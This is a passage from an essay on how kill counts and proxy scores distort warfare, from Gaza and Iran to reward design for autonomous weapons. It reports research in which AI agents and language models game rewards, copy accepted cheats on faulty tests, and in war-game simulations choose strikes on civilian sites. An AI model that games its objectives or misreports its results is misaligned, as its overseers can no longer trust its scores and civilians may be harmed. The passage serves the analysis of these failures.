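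Readers can't check anonymous accounts against service records, and some of these officers were in open conflict with Vach, whose staff had repeatedly asked his superior to intervene. A newspaper also hears mainly from soldiers who want to talk. The testimony therefore can't show how often troops shot unarmed people. But several witnesses from two divisions described killings in which they or their own units had taken part. The soldiers mentioned praise and rivalry, but no leave, money or promotions for kills, so the incentive they described was weaker than the one in Colombia.

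### How the rule protects the count

The pattern predates December 2024. In spring 2024, Haaretz's *Israel Created ‘Kill Zones’ in Gaza* quoted a reserve officer who said that in practice a terrorist was anyone the army had killed where its forces were operating. Another officer, whose job included reporting enemy dead, said that his superiors asked him how many there were and he gave a number based on what his men had seen. He said that nobody invented bodies, but that it was impossible to determine with certainty which of the dead had been fighters.

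Suppose 100 people cross such a line in a month and five of them are fighters. If troops kill all 100 and treat crossing as proof of hostility, they will report 100 enemies killed. An inspector who checks whether each of the dead crossed the line will find no errors. Headquarters may conclude that the enemy is infiltrating in large numbers and widen the zone. If 200 people then cross and still only five are fighters, the reported threat will double.

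A survivor can reveal that soldiers misidentified the people they shot. Kubovich reports that a tank crew opened fire on four unarmed people whom a drone had spotted walking in the area. Three died, and the fourth raised his hands. Soldiers stripped him and held him in a cage until an interrogator questioned him and ordered his release. He had been trying to reach his uncles in northern Gaza. Nobody could question the other three, and officers later praised the soldiers for killing terrorists.

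American soldiers made similar assumptions in Vietnam's free-fire zones. According to the testimony, Vach went further by treating anyone who entered the zone as a scout, including women and people on bicycles. Because a scout does not need a gun, commanders who make this assumption can explain away any number of unarmed dead, which weakens the kills-to-weapons ratio as a check.

A person's location can be reasonable evidence of hostility for a while. One officer told Haaretz that for a month or two troops could follow an order to shoot anyone who approached, but after six months hungry people had to come out. Being in the same place was then weaker evidence of hostility. This officer's unit once approved a drone strike on a suspicious man about to enter its combat zone. At the last moment, the soldiers saw him walk into a square with dozens of people, market stalls and children on bicycles,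 a few yards outside the zone. They hadn't known civilians were there, and they called off the strike.

Keeping an area empty and raising a kill count also call for different behavior. A unit that only wanted the corridor empty would have good reason to mark the line, put up fences and fire warning shots. For a unit that wanted a high count, each person who crossed by mistake would be a chance to raise it, so a commander who wanted both an empty zone and a high count would have little reason to put up signs. The testimony does not show that anyone left the line unmarked for this reason, and commanders may have wanted to hide their positions.

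The army denied to Haaretz that it had defined kill zones, and pointed out that it had arrested many suspects during the fighting without harming them. The arrests show that soldiers did not shoot everyone they met, but not how the army classified the people it shot. A senior defence official said that the chief of staff had spoken clearly against killing people merely for entering a combat zone, but that some commanders still did as they pleased.

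Commanders also got around checks on air strikes. Officers told Kubovich that when the air force refused a request, Vach would advise them to use the "flash procedure", an emergency route for troops under fire or evacuating casualties. It guaranteed a strike within 30 minutes without further approval. The battalion commander in the Mekong Delta had used the same kind of exception when he falsely reported contact with the enemy.

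### Fighters with names and fighters without

Israel's military intelligence directorate also kept a database that recorded the deaths of named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian published in August 2025, reported the totals for that May. The database listed 47,653 people as active fighters, with 7,330 recorded as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. If all 8,900 fighters were in that total, they made up 17 per cent of it.

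The remaining 83 per cent may have included some fighters, because the database left out those whom analysts could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group. Intelligence sources told the magazine that the true number of dead fighters was probably higher. But the health ministry's count was probably also too low, partly because many bodies were still under rubble. If most of the missing were civilians, counting them would raise the civilian share.

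Israeli officials had given much higher figures for militants killed. Their public total fell from 13,000 to 12,000 within about a week in February 2024, rose to 17,000 in August, fell to 14,000 in October, and reached 20,000 by January 2025. Even if 20,000 of the 53,000 dead were fighters, 62 per cent would be civilians, whereas Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had claimed that roughly one civilian was killed for each militant.

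The totals of 8,900 and 20,000 differ largely because they follow different counting rules. A security source told +972 Magazine that early in the war the army had relied on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed. An intelligence officer who accompanied troops said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". He said that if he had believed the brigade he was with, he would have concluded that it had killed 200 per cent of the Hamas operatives in its area. American crews in Laos had similarly claimed more trucks than the enemy seemed to own. Requiring a name for each fighter counted prevents this inflation but misses real fighters, so the true number probably lies between the two totals.

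A battalion in Rafah, in southern Gaza, shows how the higher count could grow. The army had ordered civilians to leave a neighbourhood, and the battalion patrolled it for nearly 100 days with small drones that dropped hand grenades. A soldier who coordinated the drone attacks told +972 Magazine that they killed about one person a day. The battalion commander's daily reports listed all of them as terrorists, although the soldier recalled only one person with a knife and one encounter with armed fighters.

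Some evidence suggests that senior officers treated the total as a score. Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, sent his subordinates a daily graph of militants killed, known as the "war dashboard". Three sources said he presented it as a measure of the army's success, and one compared the officers watching it to spectators at a football match. Itzhak Brik, a retired major general and former ombudsman for soldiers, said the army had created a measure by which "the more you killed, the more you succeeded", and that this led to lying. Brik's explanation is plausible, but the dashboard alone does not show that officers killed anyone to raise the number.

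In its first statement, the army did not dispute the figures and described the count as a complex intelligence process. Three weeks later it said, without explaining the change, that the figures were incorrect and did not match the data in its systems.

Fighters can also be mistaken for civilians. For most of the war, Hamas and Islamic Jihad named almost none of their dead fighters. When they began to in 2026, The Times of Israel's *Finally naming their war dead, Gazan terror groups admit some slain journalists* found among them several men whom earlier reports had described as civilians. Islamic Jihad identified one, a footballer, as deputy commander of a rocket unit. The Committee to Protect Journalists removed eight people from its list of dead media workers after concluding that they had taken part in combat. These corrections are few compared with tens of thousands of deaths, but they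 show why witnesses' descriptions cannot establish who was a fighter.

Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025, and Israeli troops withdrew behind a new boundary called the Yellow Line. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reported in July 2026 that the army had killed at least 420 militants since the ceasefire, including some low-level fighters trying to cross that line. It compared this figure with United Nations estimates of about 1,000 deaths, some caused by Hamas, and concluded that civilians were probably less than half of those the army had killed. If the army killed exactly 420 militants, this conclusion holds only if Hamas killed more than 160 of the 1,000, but the newspaper says only "dozens" or more. The calculation also assumes that the army correctly identified the people it shot at the line.

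### Software and the demand for targets

Commanders also kept pressing for more targets, according to six intelligence officers whom the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for an April 2024 report. He reported that a program called Lavender had rated Gaza's residents by how much they resembled known militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings. The officers said that the number of people Lavender marked depended on where they set the rating threshold.

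According to the officers, a sample check had found the program wrong about one time in ten. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some officers said they spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. The Israeli military replied that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

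These accounts are also anonymous, and the military disputes them. If they are right, officers could easily meet a demand for targets without inventing any, by lowering Lavender's threshold so that it marked more people who resembled militants less closely. A longer list could also mean more bystanders killed, because the army had allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, according to +972 Magazine.

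People set the software's threshold and decided how many civilians an attack could kill. The officers' testimony concerns pressure on people and does not show that the program learned to exploit a reward.

### Eleven thousand targets in 29 days

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, in a campaign the US military called Operation Epic Fury. According to Pentagon figures in Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran*, US forces struck more than 11,000 targets, flew more than 11,000 combat sorties, and damaged or destroyed more than 150 Iranian vessels in the first 29 days. By 8 April they had struck more than 13,000 targets. LatestLY reports that more than 4,000 of these were "dynamic" targets, identified during the campaign.

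CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports more than 1,000 strikes on the first day, with targets drawn from a list that the US command for the region had kept for years. The pace then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that runs Anthropic's AI model Claude, helped generate and rank the targets.

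An air force can normally strike only as many targets as its analysts have time to find. A system like Maven relaxes that limit, which helps if the extra targets matter but also makes it easier to keep raising the tally. The published accounts do not show that American commanders chose poor targets to raise the total, or that anyone received a promotion or medal for doing so.

In *One Month at War With Iran*, Maginnis (2026), a retired US Army infantry officer, wrote that the administration was counting strikes and sunken ships as commanders in Vietnam had counted bodies, and that neither count could show whether the United States was winning. Boot made a related criticism in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, though without mentioning body counts. He quoted James Mattis, a former defense secretary, as saying that "targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy." The bombing had weakened Iran's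 military but had not toppled the government or secured its enriched uranium, and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passes.

The administration answered that the purpose of the campaign was to destroy these targets. According to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed the campaign's aims on 2 March as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and keeping it from ever having nuclear weapons. A White House official told Axios that the military was meeting or surpassing all its benchmarks.

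This is a good answer for the navy. If the aim is to destroy a fleet, the number of ships sunk measures progress directly, and Westmoreland had no comparable number. The answer is weaker for missiles, because Iran could hide launchers or build new ones. Officials did offer a better measure. Air Combat Command reported that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent since the first day, and its drone attacks by 83 per cent. But Iran might have been saving its missiles, and the remaining attacks still did serious damage. One day after Hegseth declared Iran's military "neutralized", Iranian missiles injured 29 American soldiers at a base in Saudi Arabia.

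One aim was to ensure that Iran would never have nuclear weapons. The number of targets struck was the wrong measure for that aim, since Iran still held nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium.

The tallies may also have been less exact than they sounded. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, probably had good grounds for his figures, though they would never be perfect. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?*, written after earlier American strikes on Iran in 2025, notes that NATO pilots thought they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks in the 1999 Kosovo war. A team on the ground later confirmed 93 hits and only 26 tanks completely destroyed. Counting targets struck rather than targets destroyed avoids some of this error but gives less information about the damage.

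### Somalia before and after Maven

An early version of Maven reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017, so strikes can be compared over several years. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars examined strikes that local and other sources attributed to the United States. The table takes Airwars's figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

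| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average death toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to both by finding more targets and by presenting some civilians as fighters.

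But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed this standard and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike without any new software. The military also began to rely more on private contractors.

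The Intercept, the news outlet that partnered with Airwars on the investigation, acknowledged that the figures cannot separate the effects of these causes. The figures are still evidence against the claim that Maven clearly made strikes safer, although it might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

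Official casualty figures are no substitute. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the US command for Africa acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. By that count, no civilians were killed in the two years before Maven and two were killed in the two years after.

The clearest account of Maven's part in a particular attack comes from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven correctly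 detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was the decision to treat the people in it as enemies.

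## Experiments in which AI systems game their objectives

In Gaza and Iran, people pursued the tallies, even where software helped to find targets. In experiments where AI systems themselves pursue a score, researchers have found specification gaming both during training and after deployment.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, and an algorithm makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely next time. If the reward is flawed, the system may learn to exploit the flaw. Engineers can correct the reward and retrain the system before anyone relies on it. A system can also game a task after training, when a user gives it an instruction that may be unlike anything in its training. If the instruction is badly worded, the user may discover the problem only from the result.

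### Rewards exploited in training

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their designers, most of them from the researchers involved. Two concern StarCraft II, a video game about war. In both, a separate learning program, or agent, controlled each unit in a small army.

The designers rewarded these agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One of the game's factions has shields that grow back. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let their shields recover, and damage them again. Suppose an enemy has 50 points of shield and 50 of health, and the only reward is one point for each point of damage. Destroying the enemy right away earns 100 points, while stripping its shield four times earns 200 and leaves it able to fight. All the damage is real, so even an accurate tally would not reveal the problem.

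The agents found another exploit even when the designers did not give them these extra rewards for damage. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalled that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going as planned. When the team looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area the simulator controlled. StarCraft's built-in program then took over the units and fought fairly well, so the agents could do well without learning to fight. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this.

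The third case resembles a strategy of attrition. In the game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Success is so rare that a program rewarded only for winning would learn almost nothing, so researchers usually reward the game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents kept killing monsters on the early levels instead of descending toward the amulet.

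Dharna and colleagues chose these accounts because they were surprising, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often training goes wrong. The accounts do illustrate why a designer has to consider the reward and the environment together. Damage would have been a much better measure to reward if the enemies' shields had not grown back.

### A penalty for a known exploit

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot to clean a floor of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin, which was the real goal, or cover it with a rug, which improved the sensor reading just as much. A robot trained on the sensor's score covered two patches of dirt and put none in the bin. A penalty stopped this gaming, though the test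 was small.

Osei then penalized the robot for covering dirt and for ending a run with dirt it had picked up but not delivered. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must end up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's possession, so

rise in sensor score = dirt delivered + dirt covered + dirt still carried.

The penalty applies to the last two terms, so it equals the gap between the sensor's score and the real result, even though training never measures the real result. If the program kept the penalized events at or below a fixed limit, the real result could fall short of the rise in the sensor score by at most that limit. Osei proved this but did not train a robot with such a limit.

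With the penalty, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Its final sensor score matched the first robot's, so anyone who saw only that score would have thought the two equally good. The improvement was also incomplete. The penalized robot's score rose by three, so it must have ended the run still carrying one unit, although Osei describes its behaviour as free of this fault.

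The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because Osei also gave this robot demonstrations of honest cleaning and 300 more training episodes. The test used a single floor layout. Most importantly, Osei knew both exploits in advance, and the program could always detect them. The 9th Infantry Division's headquarters had no reliable way to detect when a unit had reported a farmer as a guerrilla.

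### Task descriptions exploited in use

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested finished reasoning models, which are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that developers train to work through a problem before answering. They gave the models tasks in eight settings where an unintended action would score well.

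| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Inviting friendly customers to rate the service more often than angry ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer when the file describing the task was empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommended a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that was wrong |
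| Programming, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, known scores | Giving a wrong answer that the grader was said to favour |
| Multiple choice, choice of action | Choosing a harmful action because it promised a high reward |

The sales setting is the most similar to a body count. On the last day of the quarter, the model has too few valid sales to meet its quota. Its emails contain several ways to make up the difference, such as claiming a colleague's sale, much as some Ukrainian drone crews reportedly tried to claim each other's hits. This was one of the three settings in which models gamed most often on average.

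Every leading model in the study gamed its objective at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. These models date from 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

The researchers also looked for a link between training and gaming by comparing four pairs of openly available models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent, so a model that had gamed 10 per cent of the time would do so 13 to 27 per cent of the time after training. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the programming and data-entry settings and rose by 43 per cent in the others.

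The models may have learned to exploit tests during training, which included many programming problems, and continued to do so afterward. Greater ability may also explain part of the rise. Some earlier models had trouble making progress on complicated tasks such as data entry, and a model that makes too little progress on a task cannot game the result. The researchers could not see how the companies had trained the leading models, so they could not settle the question for those models.

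All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed their objectives more often at high effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

Better instructions reduced gaming more. When the researchers told models to skip any data-entry task they could not solve, Grok 4's rate of gaming fell to 7 per cent and every other model's to below 3 per cent. Explicitly forbidding the exploit brought gaming in the sales setting close to zero but had less effect on programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that users would rarely know every exploit in advance, so they could not forbid them all. The models occasionally remarked that they might be in a test, so they may behave differently outside one.

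### Cheating that spreads between agents

The models in that study worked alone, but armies may use autonomous weapons in groups that share information. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, each a language model working on a programming problem. One test for each problem was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass that test and to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made its code pass anyway.

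Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each agent's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These agents were copies of the same model with the same training, so they had not learned to cheat the way the StarCraft agents learned to exploit shields.

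A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated despite an explicit rule against gaming the tests.

Rejecting one agent's cheat discouraged others less than one might expect. In one experiment, the share of agents who copied a cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the next agents could still see the rejected code, and 59 of them, about a third, also cheated.

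Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied their teammates' cheats. Agents may treat a cheat's acceptance as permission. They often cited acceptance in their written reasoning, and the label experiments support this explanation. A teammate's code also gives them a method that works, whatever its label, and their copying of rejected cheats supports this second explanation. The agents copied cheats without the rivalry that Israeli officers described between divisions, since nothing in the experiments rewarded them for outdoing one another.

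Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but they worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

To test how far cheating could spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and the system did not label any of it as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours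 after the first round.

Agents did not always keep cheating when they moved to a new problem. In one experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

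One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Copying is therefore not inevitable, but the model's maker may matter less than this result suggests. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. About four-fifths of Vaid's agents used a single OpenAI model, most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems. It is not known whether drones that share targets would copy a bad attack in the same way.

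### Air combat and war games

Programs have been winning simulated battles in unexpected ways for decades. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a science-fiction war game tournament with a fleet that his program Eurisko had helped design. The fleet consisted of many slow, heavily armoured ships, which few human players would have chosen.

In August 2020, a program built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot all five times in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated gunfights organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program often attacked head-on at close range, which US Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The contest did not enforce those rules and gave the program exact information about its opponent's position.

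A more alarming example comes from a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked its own operator for calling off strikes. After news outlets around the world repeated the story, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. The story still clearly illustrates a bad kill objective, but it is not evidence of what an AI system has done.

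Recent research on air combat provides real but less dramatic examples. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated fighter aircraft to attack or escape. An attacking aircraft earned one to two points for a kill. It lost two points for being shot down, two for destroying a friendly aircraft, and five for leaving the map. As printed, the reward formula also gives more points for a kill when the aircraft has used more ammunition. This may be a misprint, since the formula's stated purpose is to encourage efficiency.

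The clearest case of gaming came when the researchers trained aircraft to escape. They added a bonus of 0.1 points for every moment that an aircraft spent far from the enemy at high speed. A run could last 300 moments, and the bonus from 20 of them cancelled the penalty for being shot down, while the bonus from 50 cancelled the penalty for leaving the map. The aircraft flew faster, but they left the map and were defeated more often. The researchers found that aircraft escaped better when trained with penalties alone.

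Selmonaj and colleagues also tested a stricter penalty for friendly fire, which applied to the victim as well as to the aircraft that fired. Friendly kills fell slightly, but the aircraft became more cautious and more fights ended in a draw. The researchers kept the original reward because they thought accepting the risk of friendly fire could improve combat performance. They knew about the trade-off and chose the version that won more often, so the program was not exploiting an oversight.

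Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, studied beyond-visual-range combat between pairs of F-16s. They initially rewarded each aircraft for its own position, such as getting close to an opponent. The aircraft then pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered, like an infantry company that hunts for kills and leaves the villages unguarded. The researchers replaced this with a team reward that rose when the team's aircraft pointed at opponents that were pointing away. The aircraft began to support each other in ways that Brazilian fighter pilots recognized from their own training.

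That is encouraging, but the tests of individual rewards were informal, and the opponents followed fixed rules. In contrast, performance got worse when Selmonaj and colleagues gave each aircraft half of its teammates' rewards as well as its own. One type of aircraft may have learned to rely on the other, which was better armed and more agile. If so, team rewards can prevent one kind of gaming while encouraging another.

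Researchers reward different things in these simulations. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a larger reward for a kill the more directly the attack comes from behind. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) awards 1,000 points for victory and deducts 1,000 for defeat, with further terms for aiming at the enemy and avoiding missiles. It adds those terms because learning is slow and unstable when the only reward comes at the end of a fight. The same problem led NetHack researchers to use the game score, and it encourages designers to return to proxies.

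None of these air-combat rewards includes a term for civilian harm or the law of armed conflict. This makes some sense when the simulation contains only fighters, but a program trained in it never has to learn to tell a fighter from an airliner.

It is harder to justify in a war game with cities. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, used a simple game developed at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. One learning program chose areas for groups of units to move to, while fixed rules controlled the units themselves. The researchers report that this combination performed better overall than either method alone. The program's score was

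own cities held + damage to the enemy − enemy cities held − own damage.

If the map has one city, controlling it earns 48 points a turn, so two turns of control are worth almost as much as destroying an enemy unit, which earns 100. A side keeps control after its unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters, so it can earn points for an unguarded city. A program could fight over a city for the whole game without losing points for harm to the people who would live there, because the score has no term for them.

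### Language models choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models played six countries. In each of 14 turns, a country could choose three actions from a list that included diplomacy, attacks on military targets, and attacks on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian site | Average strikes on civilian sites per run |
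|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

Such strikes were a small share of the models' actions. In each run, six countries chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 in all, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian site only about 1.4 per cent of the time. But a deliberate attack on a hospital or a refugee camp is a grave violation even if the other 251 choices are lawful. As a crisis went on, the models also chose strikes that would be expected to kill more civilians. Drinkall assigned each kind of civilian or dual-use target a number of deaths based on past attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

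The models did not receive points for hitting targets, so their behavior was not specification gaming. The experiment shows that some language models would choose unlawful targets even without a kill objective. The list of actions may have encouraged these choices by including a hospital as an ordinary option. All three models are also now old. Drinkall presents the experiment as a way to test models before armed forces use them, not as a forecast of how a military system would behave.

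Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment on a fielded weapon with a kill or area-denial objective. The air-combat studies reward kills or good firing positions but leave out civilians, while Drinkall's crises include civilians but do not reward kills. A closer test would reward a simulated drone for kills in a place where fighters and farmers look alike, and count how many of each it attacked. Armed forces and weapons makers may have run such tests without publishing them.

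## What the human record predicts for weapons given kill or area-denial objectives

Without published tests of weapons that earn points for kills, predictions about them have to come from the human record, experiments on other AI systems and simple arithmetic. How much of the human record applies depends on who or what is raising the score, which may be a training algorithm, the weapon itself, the people who choose between versions of it, or the unit that uses it.

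### Where the optimization happens

A training algorithm adjusts a weapon's software to earn more reward in simulated engagements, as one did for the StarCraft agents that let their enemies' shields grow back. Even if the software never changes after training, every copy carries what it learned. Engineers can look for gaming before deployment, provided the simulator contains whatever the weapon would exploit.

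Many present weapons have little scope to game their objectives in the field, for example by choosing which street to patrol. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes weapons with "last mile" autonomy, which do not search large areas for targets and may act alone only when they lose contact with their operators. The main worries about them are reliability and mistaken targets.

People can optimize a weapon for a score by repeatedly choosing between versions. Suppose a defence ministry tests five programs, buys the one with the most recorded hits, orders five variants of it and tests again. The ministry's choices select for recorded hits as a training algorithm would, even if none of the programs is designed to maximize them. If the version with the most recorded hits got them by counting farmers as fighters, the ministry will buy it unless someone checks who was hit.

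Changing a setting, such as the threshold for targeting, has the same effect. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) quotes a senior Israeli intelligence officer who said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more.

An army may also reward a unit for its weapon's score. Officers can then game the score even if the weapon's behavior is as fixed as a landmine's, because they decide where to send it, when to switch it on and how to draw its boundary. The human record applies directly to this case, including the ambition and the false reports. Ukraine's e-points already reward units for drone strikes.

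A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others. Government experts have been drafting rules for autonomous weapons under a UN convention. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. That would stop a weapon from loosening its own threshold in the field, but not a training algorithm from loosening it beforehand or an officer from loosening it on a day with few targets.

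### A weapon that counts its own kills

Imagine a weapon patrolling a district of 1,000 people, 50 of them fighters. Its classifier labels each person as an enemy or a civilian, the weapon kills everyone labelled as an enemy, and its score is the number of enemies it records as killed. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of fighters it labels as enemies, and its specificity is the share of civilians it labels as civilians. With 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, the average count is

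0.90 × 50 + 0.05 × 950 = 45 + 47.5 = 92.5.

The classifier correctly labels almost 95 per cent of the people in the district, but because civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to 1, more than half of the people it records as enemies are civilians.

Now suppose that a looser threshold raises sensitivity to 98 per cent and lowers specificity to 80 per cent. The count becomes

0.98 × 50 + 0.20 × 950 = 49 + 190 = 239.

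| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies recorded as killed | 92.5 | 239 | up 158% |
| Fighters killed | 45 | 49 | up 9% |
| Civilians killed | 47.5 | 190 | four times as many |
| Fighters' share of the dead | 49% | 21% | down 28 points |

Only 4 of the 146.5 additional dead are fighters. A headquarters that saw only the count would think the weapon had become more than twice as effective. The score also rewards going beyond the loose threshold, since labelling everyone in the district as an enemy would raise it to 1,000. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, and says that choosing the threshold is arguably where human involvement matters most.

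Engineers could lock the threshold, but the weapon or its unit might still raise the count by choosing where to patrol. At the strict setting, a trench with 60 fighters and no civilians yields 54 recorded enemies, while a market with 2,000 civilians and no fighters yields 100.

It would help to let independent analysts decide who the dead were, but counting only real fighters would not be enough. The score would still rise from 45 to 49 at the loose threshold, because the 142.5 additional civilian deaths would cost nothing. If the army deducted *c* points for each dead civilian, the strict threshold would score higher when

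45 − 47.5*c* > 49 − 190*c*,

which means when *c* is more than about 0.028, or one thirty-sixth of a kill. Such a small penalty would reverse the ranking of these two settings. But it works only if someone recognizes the dead civilians, which was rarely possible at the line in the Netzarim corridor, and it would not make the 47.5 deaths at the strict setting lawful.

The UN draft also suggests limiting how many attacks a weapon can make on its own. With a limit of 20, the weapon would score 20 at either threshold, so loosening the threshold would not raise its score. About 10 of the 20 dead would still be civilians at the strict threshold, and about 16 at the loose one.

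### A weapon that keeps a road empty

Suppose ten people live beside a closed road and each would cross it once a day for 30 days, making 300 crossings. A weapon earns a point for each crossing it prevents. Warnings turn people back nine times out of ten. Forcing the families from their homes takes three days, during which they keep crossing, and prevents every crossing after that. Killing each person on the first approach prevents all 300.

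| Method | Crossings | Score | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning people | 30 | 270 | 0 |
| Forcing people from their homes | 30 | 270 | 0 |
| Killing people | 0 | 300 | 10 |

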